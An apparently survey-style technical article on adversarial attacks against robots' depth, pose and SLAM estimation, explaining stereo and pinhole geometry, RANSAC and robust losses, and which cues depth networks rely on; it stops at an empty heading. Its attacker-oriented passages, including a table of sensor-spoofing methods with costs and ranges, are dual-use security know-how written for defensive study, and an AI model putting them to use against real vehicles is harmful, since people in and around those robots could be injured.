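# Adversarial attacks on depth, pose and SLAM in robots, and the defences against them

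## How robots measure depth, pose and position

Geometric perception is the estimation of distances, shapes, positions and orientations from sensor data such as camera images and laser scans. A drone uses it to judge its distance from a wall, a warehouse arm uses it to find how a box lies on a shelf, and a driverless car uses it to track its place on the road. An adversarial attack on geometric perception is a deliberate change to a robot's surroundings, or to the signals that reach its sensors, that makes these estimates wrong. An attacker might, for example, put a printed pattern on the back of a van, project light onto a scene, or send false laser echoes or satellite signals. A robot that acts on a wrong estimate may brake when nothing is in its way or drive into an obstacle.

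Each attack exploits a particular step in a calculation, and the calculations have a common form. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, writes it as $y_i = f_i(x) + \epsilon$. Here $x$ is the unknown, such as a car's pose (its position and orientation). Each $y_i$ is a measurement, such as the position of a wheel or headlight in the image. The function $f_i$ predicts the measurement from $x$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A front end, often a neural network, extracts the measurements from the raw data, and a back end solves for $x$. An attacker who cannot change the back end's code can still influence the measurements that the front end extracts.

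### What one image leaves open

The standard model of a camera is the pinhole. Light from every point in the scene travels in a straight line through a single point, the camera centre, and lands on an image plane. Put the origin of the coordinates at that centre, let the Z axis run along the direction of view, and a scene point (X, Y, Z) appears at

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

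pixels from the middle of the image. Z is the depth, and f is the focal length in pixels. Take f = 700. A van 1.8 m wide at a depth of 20 m covers 700 × 1.8 / 20 = 63 pixels, and so does a half-size copy of the van at 10 m. The division by Z cancels any factor that multiplies the whole scene. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, make the general point: scaling a scene, or changing its frame of reference, leaves its images exactly as they were, so every such variant is a legitimate reconstruction.

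Depth is the one number per pixel that a picture lacks, and once some other source supplies it the rest is arithmetic. Write p for the pixel as (u, v, 1), K for the matrix of the camera's internal constants (the "intrinsics": focal length and image centre), and R and t for the rotation and translation that place the camera in the world (the "extrinsics"). Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, then give the 3D point as

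$$P = R\,\bigl(D(u,v)\,K^{-1}p\bigr) + t,$$

where D(u, v) is the depth at that pixel. A false depth slides the point along its line of sight. A false R or t moves every point in the image at once.

A network that estimates depth from a single image relies on regularities in its training data, such as the usual size of cars or the way a road narrows towards the horizon. In *SpatialArena*, a benchmark of 52 geometric models, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that depth cannot be recovered from a single image without such learned priors, whereas consistent depth across several views requires correspondence, which means identifying image points that show the same physical point. Their results are consistent with this. Scores for depth from video correlated strongly with scores for multi-view reconstruction (rank correlation 0.88), but scores for single-image depth correlated only loosely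 with scores for SLAM (0.47), the task of mapping a place while tracking one's own position in it. Attacks on single-image networks and attacks on multi-view systems therefore interfere with different kinds of evidence.

### Depth from two cameras

A stereo pair gets round the scale problem with a known length. Mount two identical cameras side by side, a distance B apart (the baseline). A point that appears at $u_L = fX/Z$ in the left image appears at $u_R = f(X-B)/Z$ in the right one. Subtract, and X drops out. What remains is the disparity d, the shift in pixels between the two images, and depth follows from it:

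$$d = u_L - u_R = \frac{fB}{Z}, \qquad Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

A stereo camera with focal length f and baseline B calculates depth as $Z = fB/d$, where d is the disparity. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.5 m, a disparity of 35 pixels gives a depth of 10 m, and a disparity of 7 pixels gives 50 m. If the matching underestimates each disparity by one pixel, the first depth becomes 10.3 m, an error of 30 cm that most robots could tolerate. The second becomes 58.3 m, a potentially serious error of more than 8 m. For small errors, $\Delta Z \approx Z^2\,\Delta d/(fB)$, so the depth error caused by a given disparity error grows with the square of the distance.

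The formula itself is exact. The hard part is finding d, because the software has to decide which pixel on the right shows the same point as a given pixel on the left. Geometry narrows the search. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, set out the relation for any two pinhole cameras, the epipolar constraint:

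$$x_2^{\top} E\, x_1 = 0, \qquad E = [t]_\times R,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two image points in coordinates corrected for the intrinsics, R and t are the relative pose of the cameras, and $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that takes the cross product with t. The constraint confines the match to a line in the second image; for two cameras mounted side by side, that line is the same pixel row. It does not fix the place on the line. A false match in the correct row satisfies the constraint perfectly and still yields a false depth.

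One moving camera can replace a pair of cameras, but the baseline between its positions is unknown. The constraint still holds if t is multiplied by ten, so image pairs give the direction of travel but not the distance. The robot needs a second camera, wheel encoders or an inertial unit (a sensor for acceleration and rotation) to find the distance in metres.

### The pose of an object: keypoints and PnP

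A rigid body's pose is its position and orientation. Each takes three numbers to specify, hence the term "6D pose". Software usually represents the orientation as a 3 × 3 rotation matrix R and the position as a vector t. For people, "pose" more often means how the body is arranged, described by the positions of joints such as elbows and knees.

One common way to find an object's pose from an image starts with keypoints, distinctive points whose 3D positions on the object are on file. On a car these might be the wheel centres and the corners of the headlights. A network locates them in the image. What is left is the perspective-n-point problem (PnP): given n points $P_i$ on the object and their image positions $p_i$, find the pose that makes the projected points land on the observed ones,

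$$\min_{R,\,t}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl\lVert p_i - \pi\bigl(K(RP_i + t)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where π is the division by depth from the pinhole model. Three points leave up to four candidate poses and a fourth normally settles which is right; systems use more to average out noise. The known dimensions of the object fix the scale here, as the baseline does in stereo. Turned round, the same calculation locates the camera: if the points belong to a mapped building, R and t give the robot's own pose in it. Wang and colleagues note that PnP can likewise recover the cameras from a point map, an image in which every pixel carries the 3D position of the surface it shows.

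The PnP solver computes the pose from the keypoints without checking that they are correct. If an attacker can make the network place a headlight twenty pixels too far to the left, the solver will return the pose that best fits a headlight in that position.

### Mapping and localising at once

In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map while estimating its own position in it. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) describes the five-stage architecture that most camera-based systems still follow.

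1. Feature extraction. The front end picks out distinguishable points in each new image, for example the corners of window frames.
2. Matching. It pairs these points with points in the previous image or in the map. The SLAM literature calls this data association.
3. Motion estimate. From the pairs it computes how the camera has moved, through the epipolar constraint or PnP. Adding up these small motions is visual odometry.
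4. Optimisation. The back end adjusts the whole trajectory and the map together so that they fit all the measurements as well as possible.
5. Loop closure. When the robot returns to a place it has visited before, the system recognises it, links the two visits and corrects the trajectory in between.

Odometry alone drifts because each small error carries over into later position estimates. A heading error of one degree at the start of a straight 100 m run puts the estimated endpoint 1.7 m to the side. Cadena and colleagues reported in 2016 that the best combinations of camera and inertial unit drifted by less than 0.5% of the distance travelled, or 5 m per kilometre. They compare a map without loop closures to an endless corridor, in which two places that are really a few steps apart can appear any distance apart.

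In the optimisation stage the unknown $\mathcal{X}$ contains every pose along the way and usually every landmark (a mapped point in the scene). With noise that follows a bell curve, the most probable answer is a least-squares solution,

$$\mathcal{X}^{\star} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{X}} \sum_{k} \lVert h_k(\mathcal{X}_k) - z_k \rVert^2_{\Omega_k},$$

in which $z_k$ is a measurement, $h_k$ predicts it from the few variables $\mathcal{X}_k$ that it concerns, and $\Omega_k$ gives precise sensors more weight. A lighter version keeps only the poses. Lajoie, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, describe this as a pose graph: the nodes are poses and the edges are relative measurements between them. An odometry edge joins neighbours in time. A loop-closure edge can join the first minute of a drive to the fortieth, and everything in between has to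 bend to accommodate it.

That reach makes a mistaken loop closure damaging. Cadena and colleagues trace many failures to perceptual aliasing, in which different places, such as two identical stairwells, produce the same sensor signature. They say some wrong closures inevitably get past the front end and can severely corrupt the estimate. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022), a survey of visual loop closure, accordingly assigns detecting closures to the front end and rejecting false ones to the back end.

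### Laser scans

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from a wall 10 m away returns after about 67 nanoseconds. This produces a cloud of 3D points at metric scale without matching pixels.

Scan matching estimates the robot's pose by looking for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that best align a new scan with an earlier scan or a stored map. The classic method, iterative closest point, pairs each point $a_i$ of the scan with the nearest point $b_i$ of the map, finds the $R$ and $t$ that minimise $\sum_i \lVert Ra_i + t - b_i\rVert^2$, and moves the scan accordingly. It repeats these steps until the alignment stops changing. The paired points may not truly correspond, so from a poor starting position the method can settle on a wrong alignment in which the points still fit closely. Along a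 straight corridor with blank walls, scans from different places look alike, so the alignment fixes the distance to each wall but leaves the position along the corridor almost undetermined.

Cadena and colleagues explain that a laser-based SLAM system can also use scan matching to check a proposed loop closure, by aligning the current scan with the map and measuring how small the remaining error is.

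### Outliers, RANSAC and robust losses

An outlier is a measurement that does not fit the true geometry, whether by accident or by design. A single outlier can distort a least-squares estimate because the method squares each residual, the gap between measurement and prediction, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. Suppose five readings of one distance are 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 20.0 m. The least-squares estimate is their mean, 12.0 m, which is not close to any of the readings.

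RANSAC (random sample consensus) draws a random sample just large enough to determine an answer, computes that answer, and counts how many of the other measurements agree with it to within a tolerance. After many draws, it keeps the answer with the most agreeing measurements, called inliers, and refits it to them. In the example, a sample needs only one reading. With a tolerance of 0.3 m, the reading of 10.0 m has four inliers, including itself, the reading of 20.0 m has only itself, and the refit gives 10.0 m. To estimate the motion between two images, a sample needs five point pairs if the camera intrinsics are known. When half of all pairs are wrong, an average of one sample in 32 contains only correct pairs, and about 146 draws give a 99% chance of at least one such sample. Carlone formulates the underlying aim as consensus maximisation, the optimisation problem of finding the largest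 set of measurements that a single answer explains to within a fixed error.

The other remedy keeps every measurement but reduces the penalty on large residuals. The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 m, it gives an estimate of 10.125 m for the five readings. The 20.0 m reading still shifts the estimate, but no more than a reading of 11.0 m would. Truncated least squares goes further and caps the penalty for each residual $r$ at $\bar c^2$, making it $\min(r^2, \bar c^2)$. With $\bar c$ = 0.5 m, the total penalty is 0.27 for an estimate of 10.0 m, 1.25 for 12.0 m and 1.00 for 20.0 m, so the best estimate stays at 10.0 m and the outlier does not affect it.

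Both remedies count on false measurements to disagree with one another, an assumption that an adversary can set out to break.

### Networks that output everything at once

Since 2023, a family of neural networks has replaced much of this pipeline. *Revisiting Local Context for Long-Horizon Streaming 3D Reconstruction* (2026) lists the older stages as correspondence estimation, geometric verification, triangulation, bundle adjustment (the joint least-squares refinement of cameras and 3D points) and loop closure, and describes the newer models as replacing a substantial part of them with learned priors. The networks are "feed-forward", meaning that they compute geometry from images in a single pass, without running an optimisation for each scene. DUSt3R, the first of these networks, handled two images at a time.

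VGGT, from the University of Oxford and Meta, accepts up to hundreds of images. For each image it returns the camera parameters (nine numbers for rotation, translation and field of view), a depth map, a point map and features for tracking points across images. It places all of this in the coordinate frame of the first camera and takes under a second. Some of these outputs can be computed from others, but Wang and colleagues found that training on all of them raised accuracy. They also found that 3D points computed from the predicted depth and camera were more accurate than those the network predicted directly.

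Depth Anything 3, from ByteDance, predicts only a depth map and a ray map, which stores the origin t and direction d of each pixel's line of sight. A 3D point is then t + D·d, where D is the depth. On a benchmark they built themselves, Lin and colleagues report average gains over VGGT of 35.7% in camera pose and 23.6% in geometry. VGGT's successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), predicts only cameras and depth maps, although its training still penalises errors in point maps. It ranks first overall in SpatialArena. The gains from one model to the next depend on the scene. *VG3R* (2026) compares all three on camera trajectories, and on TUM-dynamics, a set of indoor recordings with people moving about, their errors are practically equal, at 0.011 to 0.013. On the animated film Sintel, the error falls from 0.171 for VGGT to 0.127 for Depth Anything 3 and 0.087 for VGGT-Ω.

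SLAM systems still use a back end, at least for long journeys. In Chen and colleagues' tests, no feed-forward model processed the longest SLAM recordings, of up to 18,846 frames, on its own. Pi-Long, which performed best on those recordings, splits the input into chunks for such a model. *UniSim-SLAM* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for networks that take many views, in which the network produces submaps and a conventional optimiser aligns them and adjusts the whole.

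Bratulić and colleagues found some evidence that the networks compute geometry internally and some that they rely on learned patterns of what scenes tend to look like. They trained small read-out networks on the intermediate layers of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 and could recover the epipolar geometry of an image pair, although none of the three was trained to predict it. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, this geometry emerges around layers 12 to 14, together with attention patterns that link corresponding points, and disabling those patterns degraded it. Yet when parts of the scene were hidden, VGGT still inferred correspondences for which the images held no evidence. An engineer who replaces a classical pipeline with such a network also loses the RANSAC step, which counted inliers and discarded the other matches. This is one reason why attacks on VGGT deserve attention.

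### How researchers score the error

The simplest measure of depth accuracy is the average error in metres. Benchmarks more often use the absolute relative error (AbsRel), which is the mean of |estimated − true| / true over all pixels, and the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. In SpatialArena, the best AbsRel for single images was between 2.4% and 8.0% on the public datasets and 14.2% on the benchmark's own large, uncontrolled scenes. At a true depth of 10 m, an error of 14.2% is about 1.4 m.

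A pose error has two parts, an angle in degrees for the rotation and a distance for the translation. For trajectories the usual figure is the absolute trajectory error (ATE), the root mean square of the distances between estimated and true camera positions:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat c_i - c_i\rVert^2}.$$

The absolute trajectory error (ATE) is the root mean square of the position errors, so large errors get extra weight. If 99 of 100 positions are exact and one is 10 m off, the ATE is 1 m. The relative pose error (RPE) compares the motion over short stretches, so it measures the drift within each stretch rather than the accumulated drift.

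Many models predict geometry only up to an unknown scale, so evaluators compute most of these scores after aligning the estimate with the ground truth. Chen and colleagues found that aligning in the wrong space (depth where the model predicts inverse depth) nearly tripled one model's AbsRel. They also found that the standard alignment for trajectories understated the error of failing methods by up to 2.6 times, because a few outlier frames skew the whole alignment. It can therefore understate the effect of a successful attack, which produces failing trajectories. An attack that doubled every depth in an image would not change a scale-aligned score, but a robot has no ground truth to align with and would misjudge every gap by a factor of two. Errors measured in metres without alignment are therefore a safer guide to harm.

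### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model errs on it, often by an amount that a person would overlook. For a depth network g, an image I and the true depth D, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\bigl(g(I+\delta),\,D\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

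where L measures the error and the condition stops any pixel from changing by more than ε. The search relies on the same gradients as training does. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error; the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it, a small step at a time. The attacker can also replace D with a chosen false depth and minimise the distance to that, which steers the estimate towards a particular wrong answer.

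An attacker outside the robot can rarely edit individual pixels in its images, but can print an adversarial patch or show one on a screen. An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers a limited area and may use any colours within it. To make the patch work from more than one position, the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated distances, viewing angles and lighting conditions. A universal perturbation is a single change δ that causes errors on many different images, so an attacker can use it against a moving robot without knowing in advance what the camera will record.

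In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these and has to work from the model's outputs on test inputs, or with no access to the model at all. Black-box attacks are possible because an attack optimised against one model often transfers to another that learned the same task. The attacker can therefore build the pattern on a substitute, such as a published network, and try it on the target. How well an attack transfers has to be measured for each pair of models, and the white-box success rate does not predict it.

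## What counts as an attack on geometric perception

In an attack on geometric perception, somebody chooses, from the changes physically open to them, one that makes a robot's estimate of a distance, shape or pose wrong. Let A be that set of changes. Let s stand for everything the attacker does not control, such as the viewing angle and the daylight, z(a, s) for the sensor data that follow from a change a, g for the estimator, and x(a, s) for the true geometry. The attacker then looks for

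$$\max_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, e\bigl(g(z(a,s)),\, x(a,s)\bigr),$$

where e measures the geometric error, for example in metres. An attacker who wants a particular false answer x* minimises e(g(z(a, s)), x*) instead. The pixel attack defined earlier is the special case in which A holds every change to the image no larger than ε.

The true geometry depends on the attacker's change, a, because some changes alter the scene itself. If someone parks a van across a lane, a robot that stops for it has estimated the geometry correctly. The maximum describes an ideal attacker. A real one stops at a change that works, and may find it by trial and error. The change need not reach the maximum, as long as the attacker chooses it for its effect on the estimate.

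Much depends on what A includes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attacker rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of a situation where those rules apply. For a robot, that means saying who could make the change, with what equipment and from where.

### Errors with a size and a direction

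A classifier's label for a stop sign is either right or wrong, so researchers can score an attack by counting the wrong labels. A depth estimate can be wrong by 20 cm or by 20 m, and it also matters whether it is too low or too high, because a car that underestimates the gap ahead brakes too early and one that overestimates it brakes too late. An error of one metre in a car's position is often harmless along the road, but to the side it can put a wheel over the centre line.

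Errors in estimated motion also add up. Suppose an attack on visual odometry turns the estimated heading another 0.01° to the left in every frame, as the car moves one metre. After 200 frames the heading is off by 2° and the estimated position is about 3.5 m too far left, roughly the width of a lane. Random errors of the same typical size would largely cancel, leaving a sideways error of about 0.3 m. An attacker can therefore do serious damage with errors that look like ordinary noise in any single frame.

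### Weather, faults and bad luck

Bad weather is not an attack on geometric perception, because nobody chooses it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) formalise this distinction for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over disturbances such as snow and blur, weighted by how often they occur, while adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change tailored to it. The same distinction applies to geometric perception, with geometric error in place of accuracy.

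An attack can have the same physical cause as a fault and differ only in being deliberate. A scratch that road grit leaves on a camera lens is a fault. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) presents an attack in which scratches on the lens shift the estimated depth, and a mechanic might mistake those scratches for ordinary wear.

Some researchers use the word "adversarial" more loosely. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) apply it to fog, rain, darkness, dirty or cracked lenses, compressed video and lost frames. Their software adds these effects to recorded sequences and runs SLAM systems on the result. They tested seven systems on three datasets, but did not test all seven under any single condition. Severity is expressed in physical units. For fog, it is set by the visibility V in metres, and the light from a surface at distance d is reduced to a fraction exp(−3.912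 d/V), which is 2% when d equals V.

The software can also search for the setting at which a system fails. The user sets a failure criterion, in these tests an absolute trajectory error above 1.5 m, and the program repeatedly halves the interval between a setting that passes and one that fails. Hefny and colleagues ran this search on two combinations of system and disturbance that had already failed in coarser tests. On a darkened, foggy driving sequence, the error of ORB-SLAM3, a classical feature-based system, rose from 0.30 m to 28.3 m when visibility fell from 24 m to 21 m. Photo-SLAM had an error of 0.22 m with 45% of its frames missing at random and lost track altogether at 47%.

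An engineer can use thresholds this sharp, for example to make a vehicle slow down well before the fog gets that thick. But they reveal little about what an adversary could do, because the search varies only one parameter and nobody optimised the fog's pattern against ORB-SLAM3. A pass at 24 m doesn't show whether the system would withstand a printed pattern in clear air. The frame-drop result comes closest to a security finding, because someone who interferes with a robot's video link could suppress frames. The 47% is an upper bound on the share of frames an attacker would need to suppress, since an attacker who chooses which frames to drop needs no more than random dropping does and may need far fewer.

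In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) compared the effects of random and optimised weather on networks that estimate optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames. They first rendered 3,000 falling particles at random into scenes from an animated film. Then they used an optimiser to adjust the particles' positions, colours and transparency to push the network towards an output of no motion. For RAFT, a widely used network, random particles changed the output by 3.80 pixels on average and optimised ones by 8.32, although viewers could hardly tell the two apart. Retraining RAFT on random snow cut the effect of random snow from 4.19 to 0.91 pixels, but that of optimised snow only from 9.93 to 3.76. Schmalfuss and colleagues concede that manipulating real weather is "clearly impossible", so their result measures the gap between the average and the worst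 case rather than a threat on the road.

A good score in one kind of test also does not guarantee a good score in the other, so a SLAM system that copes well with fog may still be easy to attack, and vice versa. The strongest pixel attack that Schmalfuss and colleagues tried changed the output of the flow network FlowFormer more than that of the older FlowNet2 (14.7 against 11.8 pixels), but optimised snow changed it far less (7.1 against 16.8). In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), training classifiers on adversarial examples improved their average score across common corruptions but made them much worse in fog and at altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, their accuracy was 55%, against 85% for the ordinary model.

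### A tiled wall, a mirror and a billboard

When the stereo camera of the earlier examples (focal length 700 pixels, baseline 0.5 m) faces a wall of identical tiles 20 cm wide from 5 m away, the pattern repeats every 28 pixels and the correct disparity is 70 pixels. If the matching slips by one tile, the measured disparity is 42 or 98 pixels, and the wall appears to be 8.3 m or 3.6 m away. This error is not an attack if an architect chose the tiles for their looks. But *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes an attack on visual SLAM that works by the same means. Duplicated patches of texture make two places look alike, and the robot's estimated position drifts. The definition also covers somebody who leaves the wall alone and blocks another corridor so that the robot has to pass the wall, because the barrier is then the chosen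 change.

A mirror can produce a false depth even when the software matches the camera images correctly. Suppose a mirror is 3 m from the robot and a box is 2 m in front of the mirror. Both cameras see the reflected box, the software pairs its points correctly, and the calculated depth is 5 m. A LiDAR pulse that bounces off the mirror to the box and back also gives 5 m, so both measurements put the box 2 m behind the mirror. An ordinary mirror in a shop is a hazard for the robot's designer to deal with, but it becomes an attack when somebody puts it there to make a wall look like an open passage. This attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the software.

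The billboard with a photograph of a road on it works mainly against systems that estimate depth from a single image. A stereo pair can also measure disparity. Every part of the billboard has a disparity of about 12 pixels at 30 m, whereas a real road surface 100 m away would have 3.5. As with the tiles, whether this is an attack depends on why the picture is there. Intent doesn't change the error in a given encounter, but it does affect how often the error occurs and whether two safeguards fail together. An attacker may deliberately make both fail at once, which seldom happens by accident.

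### Where an attacker gets in

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" that reviews 71 papers on sensor spoofing, assume an outsider. This attacker cannot alter the vehicle's settings or install software on it, and can only change the surroundings or interfere with what the sensors receive. Xu and colleagues classify each attack by the properties of the equipment, the way the attacker operates it, the victim, and the goal. Much of their comparison concerns practical matters such as price and distance:

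| Technique | Equipment cost | Distance | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sticker | under $100 | over 5 m | yes |
| Light shone at a scene or camera | up to $1,000 | over 5 m | yes, unless infrared |
| False LiDAR echoes | over $1,000 | up to about 100 m | no |
| False satellite signals | from $223 | 40 m | no |
| Sound aimed at an inertial unit | $100 to $1,000 | about 38 m | yes, it is loud |
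| False ultrasonic echoes | under $100 | up to 2 m | no |
| False radar echoes | over $1,000 | 26 m | no |

Attacks that use objects in the scene require the least from an attacker, who can print a pattern or place an object on the robot's route, then leave before the robot arrives. Bystanders can also see the pattern, but this is probably the most realistic entry point for attacking a camera.

An attack with projected light requires a line of sight and a device that is running at the right moment, but the attacker can switch the light on for one robot and leave nothing behind. The attacker can also use infrared light, which many cameras register but people cannot see. Projection is harder in daylight because the projected light has to be visible against sunlight.

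To forge a sensor's signal, an attacker needs hardware that matches the sensor's timing or frequency. For LiDAR, most of the cost is a delay generator priced in the thousands of dollars; the photodiode, laser diode and driver together cost about $170. Sound can fool an inertial unit by making the tiny masses inside it resonate, so the sensor registers motion that is not happening. Damaging the sensor also belongs in this category, though scratching a lens requires touching the robot once, and the attack then moves with that vehicle instead of staying at one location.

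To change individual image pixels, an attacker needs access to the data passing between the camera and the perception software. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) describes attacks that fed altered colour and depth images to a SLAM system with a learned feature detector. The altered depth images could be disastrous for the system. An attacker with this access could often forge the pose directly, so pixel attacks are more useful as a worst-case test than as a forecast of what criminals will do, except against robots that send their video over a poorly protected network.

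An attacker can poison a robot's training data long before the robot operates. The attacker must get poisoned examples into a dataset, or publish network weights that a manufacturer adopts, and usually must later show the robot the trigger that activates the backdoor. This is plausible where companies build on public data and models. Li and colleagues list such backdoors for 3D object detectors and LiDAR segmentation, but none for depth, pose or SLAM.

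An attacker can tamper with a stored map if they have write access to the server that holds it or can be present while a robot records the place. Li and colleagues report two attacks on learned scene models, both using altered input pictures. One made the model render photorealistic views of a false scene, and the other made it use excessive memory. Server access is hard to get, but a falsified map persists after the attacker has left and misleads every robot that loads it.

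In collaborative SLAM, robots also exchange relative poses and parts of their maps. An attacker who has taken over one of the robots, or can join an unauthenticated network, can send a false pose without first deceiving a camera. How realistic this attack is depends mostly on how the robots authenticate one another. Xu and colleagues exclude communications, jamming and backdoors from their taxonomy. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) includes communication between vehicles among the phases an attacker can target.

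### Damage, steering and feedback

An untargeted attack is meant to cause any large error, while a steering attack is meant to cause a specific error chosen by the attacker. For visual place recognition, which finds a robot's location by matching its view to stored images, *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) distinguishes attacks that make a system mistake one place for another from attacks that stop it recognising a place at all. Failing to recognise a place may only make a SLAM system miss a loop closure, but mistaking one place for another can add a false loop closure, as happens in a later experiment with printed patches.

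Steering the output to one particular answer is harder because fewer changes produce it, but the error can be smaller and harder to notice. A robot that loses track entirely can detect this and stop, while one that estimates a plausible pose two metres to the left of its true position carries on. Hefny and colleagues count lost tracking as the failure of a SLAM system, which is reasonable for accuracy, but a plausible wrong pose may be worse for safety.

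Most experiments run in open loop, where the attacked system processes a recording and its errors do not affect the next image. In a closed loop, the robot steers using the false estimate. The effect may grow if the robot turns towards the pattern, or end if it turns away and the pattern leaves the field of view. A large error on a recording is therefore evidence that the estimator is vulnerable, but it does not establish that a vehicle would crash.

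Xu and colleagues trace seven paths from a false reading to a wrong action. Three start with a false state of the vehicle, such as its position or speed, and lead to unstable control, a bad immediate decision or a wrong route. Two start with a false picture of the surroundings. The last two go through the loop of sensing and action twice. In one of these, sound disturbs the inertial unit, the camera's stabiliser compensates for motion that never happened, and the resulting blur causes object detection errors. Only 3 of the 42 works they counted for this comparison studied a double pass.

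Xu and colleagues also derived 103 possible attack vectors from a diagram of how a robot's functions feed one another. Earlier work had carried out 26 of them, and the other 77 are possibilities that it had not demonstrated. The team judged most of these easy to build with known techniques and devised two new methods for the rest, one to move an obstacle in a LiDAR scan and one to falsify a position through a camera or LiDAR. They tested their prototypes with driving recordings, so the attacks could not change how the vehicle moved or what it sensed next.

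### Where the surveys leave geometry thin

Most of the literature on attacks against robots deals with errors in identifying or detecting objects. *RenderBender* (2025) covers attacks built with differentiable rendering, which lets an optimiser adjust a simulated 3D scene according to its effect on the image. In 18 of 24 attack papers, the goal was a wrong label, and in 17 it was a wrong detection, with some papers covering both. The goal was a wrong depth in one paper and a wrong motion in one, which presented the snow attack by Schmalfuss and colleagues. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 237 papers, and their account of the perception layer focuses on object detectors, segmentation networks and sensor fusion. Cars were the target in 38 of the 48 works that Xu and colleagues compared, far more than drones or warehouse vehicles.

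Li and colleagues devote a chapter to spatial perception. Of the 28 attacks in its table, 7 concern depth, pose or SLAM, and most of the others target 3D object detectors and trackers. A separate chapter covers several dozen attacks and defences for satellite receivers and inertial units. The table of defences for spatial perception lists none for depth or pose estimators. Its two entries on SLAM were not built to withstand an attacker. One adds sound to help with moving scenes, and the other combines localisation with collision avoidance.

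## Attacks on depth from a single image

In monocular depth estimation, a network estimates depth from a single image. A toy car at 1 m can look exactly like a real car ten times as large at 10 m, so the network has to rely on cues learned in training, which an attacker can try to falsify.

### Position in the image counts for more than size

A network in a car could judge the distance to another vehicle from its apparent size. If H is the vehicle's real height and h its height in the image, the distance is

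$$Z = \frac{f\,H}{h},$$

which works only if the network has learned how tall such vehicles are. It could also use the point where the vehicle touches the road:

$$Z = \frac{f\,Y}{y - y_h},$$

where Y is the height of the camera above the road, y is the image row of the contact point and $y_h$ is the row of the horizon, both counted downwards. This formula requires no knowledge of the vehicle, but it assumes a flat road and a known camera height and tilt. It has the same form as the stereo equation, with the camera height in place of the baseline, and its errors grow with distance in the same way. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 700 pixels, a car at 10 m touches the road 105 pixels below the horizon, and a car at 30 m only 35 pixels below it. If the network places the contact point 5 pixels too high, 10 m becomes 10.5 m and 30 m becomes 35 m.

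Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which cue four networks use to estimate depth on KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into others, at up to three times the original distance. In one set of test images, both the size and the position of the car changed with distance, as in reality. When only the position changed, all four networks still roughly followed the distance. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same in all four, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

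Reliance on position makes depth estimates sensitive to camera pitch. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate a camera pitching up or down by two or three degrees. All four networks underestimated the resulting shift of the horizon, and their estimates of the distance to obstacles changed. A car's distance estimates may therefore be wrong when its nose dips under braking, even without an attacker.

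In an earlier preprint that covers only one of the networks, MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon also examined how it separates obstacles from the road. In its depth maps, a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road appeared as flat road surface. When a dark shadow was added underneath, the network detected both, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors. It also detected a plain black triangle as an obstacle. Removing the middle of a car made almost no difference, but removing the bottom edge made the network detect two thin objects where the car's sides had been. Converting the images to greyscale raised the absolute relative error only from 12.4% to 13.0%, while giving every object one flat colour, with no light and dark areas inside it, raised the error to 24.4%. For this network, an attacker has most to gain from changing the contrast within an object and the edge where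 it meets the ground.

Later networks use a different mix of cues. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023) repeats the tests on DPT, a transformer network. The contact point still mattered, though less than for MonoDepth, and the size of a familiar object now contributed to the estimate. DPT found the fridge without a shadow and coped better with a pitched camera. It had also trained on a larger and more varied set of images, so the architecture may not explain the improvement. Either way, an attack that relies on a missing shadow is unlikely to work on every network.

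### Small changes to every pixel

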